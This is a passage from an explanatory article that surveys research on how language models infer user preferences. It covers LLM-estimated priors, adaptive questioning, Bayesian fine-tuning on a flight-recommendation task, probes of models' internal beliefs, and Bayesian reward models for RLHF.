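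The comparison with the older systems is less informative than it looks. *GUIDE* ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the older systems on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so some of the difference may come from the language models. Each investor also began with a message about their aims, and five investors cover little of the variety among real ones.

### A prior for someone new

A language model is trained on a lot of text about what people like, so it may be able to supply a prior before the first question. But utility has no natural unit, so the model has no basis for setting a traveller's weight on time to −0.3 rather than −3.

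Arcanjo and colleagues therefore ask the language model for amounts of money. They give the model a short description of the choice and the user, such as a woman of 39 to 54 who commutes by train in second class, and it estimates how many Swiss francs she would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 francs, a minute is worth half a franc, so the weight on a minute of travel is half the weight on a franc of cost, and both weights are negative. When money doesn't fit the problem, the model rates each feature from −100 to 100.

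Estimates from the language model Qwen3-32B set the centre of a bell-curve prior. The researchers also asked the model for a plausible range around each estimate, but the ranges were far too narrow. They had to be about 16 times wider before the system learned from a person's choices as fast as it did with a fixed spread, so the final method uses the fixed spread instead.

The researchers tested the prior on choices that real people had already made, in six surveys and one set of London travel diaries. Each question had two to four options. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted the choices of 100 people per dataset before the system had seen any of their choices. The survey-based prior in the last column comes from the choices of 284 to 1,204 other people.

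| Choice | Options per question | Broad prior centred on zero | Language model's prior | Survey-based prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 2–3 | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 4 | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, United States | 3 | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 3 | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 2 | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 3 | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
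| Credit cards | 2 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The language model's prior beat the broad one on every dataset, though the two largest gains are inflated because the broad prior did worse than guessing on those datasets. By log-loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes, the language model's prior did as well as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. By accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about six people, except for beer, where it matched a survey of about 65.

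The advantage over the broad prior also faded quickly. For London trips, electric cars and beer, one observed choice removed the advantage in accuracy. Leaving out the description of the user usually made little difference, so most of the value came from general knowledge of the choice, such as that travellers dislike long journeys. The surveys had fixed the questions in advance, so these results don't show how many questions a better prior would save a system that chooses its own.

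A company can use data from earlier users to learn a better prior, even when the product is text. If two people ask an assistant how to treat back pain, one may want a lot of anatomical detail and the other plain language. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each user by their preferences on 15 criteria for such a reply, for example a conversational tone or formal definitions. The system learns how these preferences are correlated from the complete profiles of other users. When a new user rejects a conversational tone, it infers that they probably want formal definitions and asks about those next.

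The user rates one criterion per question, so the system only has to score 15 possible questions, of which it asks five. A language model then writes a reply for the predicted profile, and a judge, also a language model, grades how well the reply suits the user. On the grading scale, a reply written without any information about the user scores 0 and one written from the user's full profile scores 100.

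The system scored 80.8 on average across medical, mathematical, social and everyday problems. A language model with eight billion parameters, trained with reinforcement learning to ask good questions, scored 68.5. On the mathematical problems, this model had learned to ask every user the same sequence of questions.

But a system that asked nothing and assumed average tastes scored 75.5, so the five questions added only about five points. Random questions closed 21% of the remaining gap, compared with 24% for questions chosen adaptively, a difference of about what one more question would add. Knowing how preferences are correlated mattered much more than choosing the best question. All the users were simulated, and each cared about only two to four criteria on average.

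### Inferring preferences from flights

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a task small enough to solve exactly, so their inferences can be checked against the right answer. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one to a simulated traveller and then learns which flight the traveller prefers. After each round, the researchers tested the assistant's predictions on 100 new sets of three flights.

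The traveller's utility is linear, and each of the four weights is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. That makes 5⁴ = 625 combinations, or 624 preference profiles after excluding the one whose weights are all 0. An exact Bayesian assistant starts by giving all 624 the same probability. After each choice, it eliminates the profiles that contradict the choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility across the remaining profiles. With so few profiles, it needs no particles or other approximation.

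Five choices among three flights can produce only 3⁵ = 243 different sequences, so even this assistant can't always identify the profile. It also can't choose which flights to show, so it sets the standard for inference from a given set of choices but not for asking good questions.

The table shows how often each assistant predicted the traveller's choice. Random guessing is right 33% of the time.

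| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to imitate the exact assistant | 57% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on correct answers | 48% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to imitate the exact assistant | 57% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37% | 37% |
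| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on correct answers | 43% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained to imitate the exact assistant | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, untrained | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untrained | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The small models with no extra training on this task learned almost nothing after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step, giving them the flights as plain numbers and extending the conversation to 30 rounds did not meaningfully improve their results. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, such models often fall back on simple rules, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option.

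For the extra training, the researchers generated ten conversations for each profile. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller preferred. In the other, the exact Bayesian assistant made the recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. All three models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because the guesses reflect how uncertain an assistant should be at each stage, while the correct answer in the first round depends on preferences that no assistant could know yet.

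The new skill carried over to other tasks. On a similar task with hotels, the three models trained to imitate the exact assistant reached 59% to 66% after the last round, compared with 36% to 41% for the untrained models. On a shopping task with real product descriptions and simulated shoppers, they reached 69% to 73%, compared with 43% to 59%. The shopping result is more interesting because a full set of preference profiles for shirts would be hard to write down.

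The study also had people in two roles. Some acted as the assistant for 48 of the simulated travellers, and the table shows their results. They improved between the first and last rounds but were much less accurate than the exact assistant.

Another 500 people acted as travellers. They stated their preferences for each feature and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The untrained models predicted these choices well from the start, since many people want a cheap flight, but they did not become more accurate when given more of a person's choices. The models trained to imitate the exact assistant did improve, and they ended up more accurate than the exact assistant.

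A wrong prior and a wrong response model help explain this result. The exact assistant assumes that all 624 profiles are equally common and that travellers never make mistakes, but many participants made choices that contradicted their stated preferences. A single such choice can eliminate a person's true profile. An exact assistant with a realistic prior and response model might have done better than the language models.

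The untrained models in this study are now old. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (Kim, Kovach and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and versions of Gemini and Claude on a different problem. A simulated customer divides a budget between two assets. Only one will pay out, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. The customer's choices depend on risk aversion and on disappointment aversion, which puts extra weight on the worse outcome. The models saw up to 125 of the customer's past choices and recommended how to divide 25 new budgets.

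The recommendations generally improved with more past choices, but not equally for all customers. GPT-5 learned risk aversion better than disappointment aversion. Gemini did best with customers who were strongly averse to disappointment, and Claude learned across the widest range. Customers could divide the budget in any proportion, so the option set was continuous, but the utility function depended on just two numbers. Newer models can therefore learn from choices without special training, though how well they learn depends on the kind of preference.

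### Whether the trained models hold beliefs

A model could imitate the exact assistant's recommendations without representing anything like a posterior. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for a posterior inside the trained models from the flight study, mainly Gemma 2 9B.

The first tests measured behaviour. The model trained to imitate the exact assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on correct answers. When the imitating model disagreed, it usually leaned towards the assistant's second choice rather than its third. Changing the order of the first four rounds made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires.

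Next, the researchers tried to read the probabilities of the traveller's preferences from the model's internal activity. They fitted a linear formula, called a probe, to the numbers the model computes at each layer. From about layer 15 of 42 onward, the probes recovered probabilities similar to the exact assistant's. The probes worked for both trained models, but the match was closer for the one trained to imitate the assistant.

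Information can be present in a model without affecting what it does. To test whether it had an effect, the researchers took the pattern of activity typical of, say, a strong preference for low prices and blended it into each model's activity during a conversation. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed when, and only when, the exact assistant's would have. The imitating model was right 77% of the time and the model trained on correct answers 52%, where chance is 50%. So only the imitating model clearly used its beliefs, though not fully.

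The researchers also used the probes to read each model's beliefs, then calculated exactly which flight was best given those beliefs. Choosing flights this way raised the imitating model's agreement with the exact assistant only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors come from inaccurate beliefs. The other model's agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so its beliefs contained useful information that it had not used in its own choices.

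How the model updates its beliefs is less clear. The exact assistant carries a posterior from each round to the next. When the researchers blocked the model's internal connections so that information could pass only from one round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When the model could only gather the evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell to 68%. The model probably relies more on looking back over the whole conversation than on revising a running posterior, but neither description fits it well.

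A system that chooses its own questions needs beliefs about the person's preferences that it can calculate with, and one way to get them is to ask the language model. Qiu and colleagues had a simulated traveller ask the model to rate, from 1 to 5, how much the traveller cared about price and the other features. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than the ones the model gave directly.

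In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate the expected value of information (EVOI). The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then predicts the answers to each candidate question and re-estimates the probabilities given each answer. The system asks the question with the highest EVOI if that value exceeds a fixed penalty for taking the user's time. Otherwise, it acts without asking.

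One test used a version of the flight task with eight features, in which the system could ask questions before predicting a sixth choice among three flights. Another compared guessing one of 100 animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing one of 15 diseases, worth 10. The higher stakes justify asking more questions to reduce doubt by the same amount, but a rule based only on the model's confidence would ignore the stakes. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, although the researchers had tuned some of the alternatives separately for each task.

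The probabilities come from the language model rather than from Bayes' rule, so they aren't guaranteed to be consistent. If a model is as overconfident about a user as Qwen3-32B was in Arcanjo and colleagues' work, it will underestimate the EVOI of its questions and stop asking too soon.

### When every possible text is an option

Companies that train chatbots also ask people to compare options, in this case replies written by the chatbot. A typical language model builds text from about 50,000 words and parts of words, which allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ different texts of 100 pieces each. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are too numerous for any system to search.

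The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each reply a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot to write replies that score higher. The reward model is a utility function for texts, and it predicts people's choices with the logistic model at τ = 1. Standard training produces a single best estimate of this function without a posterior, so the developers can't tell which comparisons would teach them most.

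A posterior over the whole network is out of the question. The network in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* is tiny by current standards, with about 70 million parameters, and a matrix of the covariances between them would have about five quadrillion entries. The 2025 study therefore keeps a posterior only over the last layer. The earlier layers convert a text y into a list h(y) of about 512 numbers, and the last layer multiplies them by weights and adds the results:

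u(y; w) = w·h(y)

This is the linear model again, with learned features and d ≈ 512, so the covariance matrix has about 262,000 entries, which an ordinary computer can handle. The system computes the posterior with the Laplace approximation, as in Gaussian process models of utility.

To choose a question, the system has the chatbot write several replies to the same prompt and considers only those replies as options. It draws one set of weights from the posterior and picks the best reply under those weights. It pairs this reply with either another strong reply or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain, and a setting controls the balance between the two.

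The answers in the test came from another reward model, PairRM, not from people. After 1,400 comparisons, the new method predicted 58% to 60% of PairRM's choices on unseen prompts, depending on the setting, compared with 56% for a reward model trained on random pairs (averages over three runs). In a single run with 3,500 comparisons, the new method predicted 59% to 64% and the model trained on random pairs predicted 55%. The new method did better at every setting, but all the reward models were only slightly better than guessing, and the one trained on random pairs did no better with more data. The study didn't test whether a chatbot trained with the new method's reward model would write better replies.

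The posterior covers only the last layer. The developers also trained part of the earlier network, about six million parameters in all, but the posterior doesn't include uncertainty about the resulting features. If the features miss something that people care about, such as whether a joke is funny, the system can be confident and wrong.

The calculation is manageable with 512 weights, but learning them from one person takes too many answers. By the counting argument for linear utility, each halving of the error takes on the order of 512 more comparisons. A company can pool answers from thousands of people, but the result describes their shared taste rather than any one person's.

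Reward factorisation, the approach of a 2025 method called PReF, reduces the number of weights for each person. The designer first uses many people's comparisons to learn a small number J of base scores for texts, r₁ to r_J. Each person's utility is then a mixture of them:

u(y; w) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + w_J r_J(y)

Only the mixture w differs between people. With ten base scores, the posterior covers ten weights, as many as for the student rentals, and each halving of the error takes on the order of ten answers instead of 512. Bose and colleagues use 15 criteria for a similar purpose, but these have names and the user can rate them directly. In both cases, what the system can learn about a new person depends on earlier people. If someone cares about a quality that no base score measures, the replies will fit them poorly however many questions they answer.
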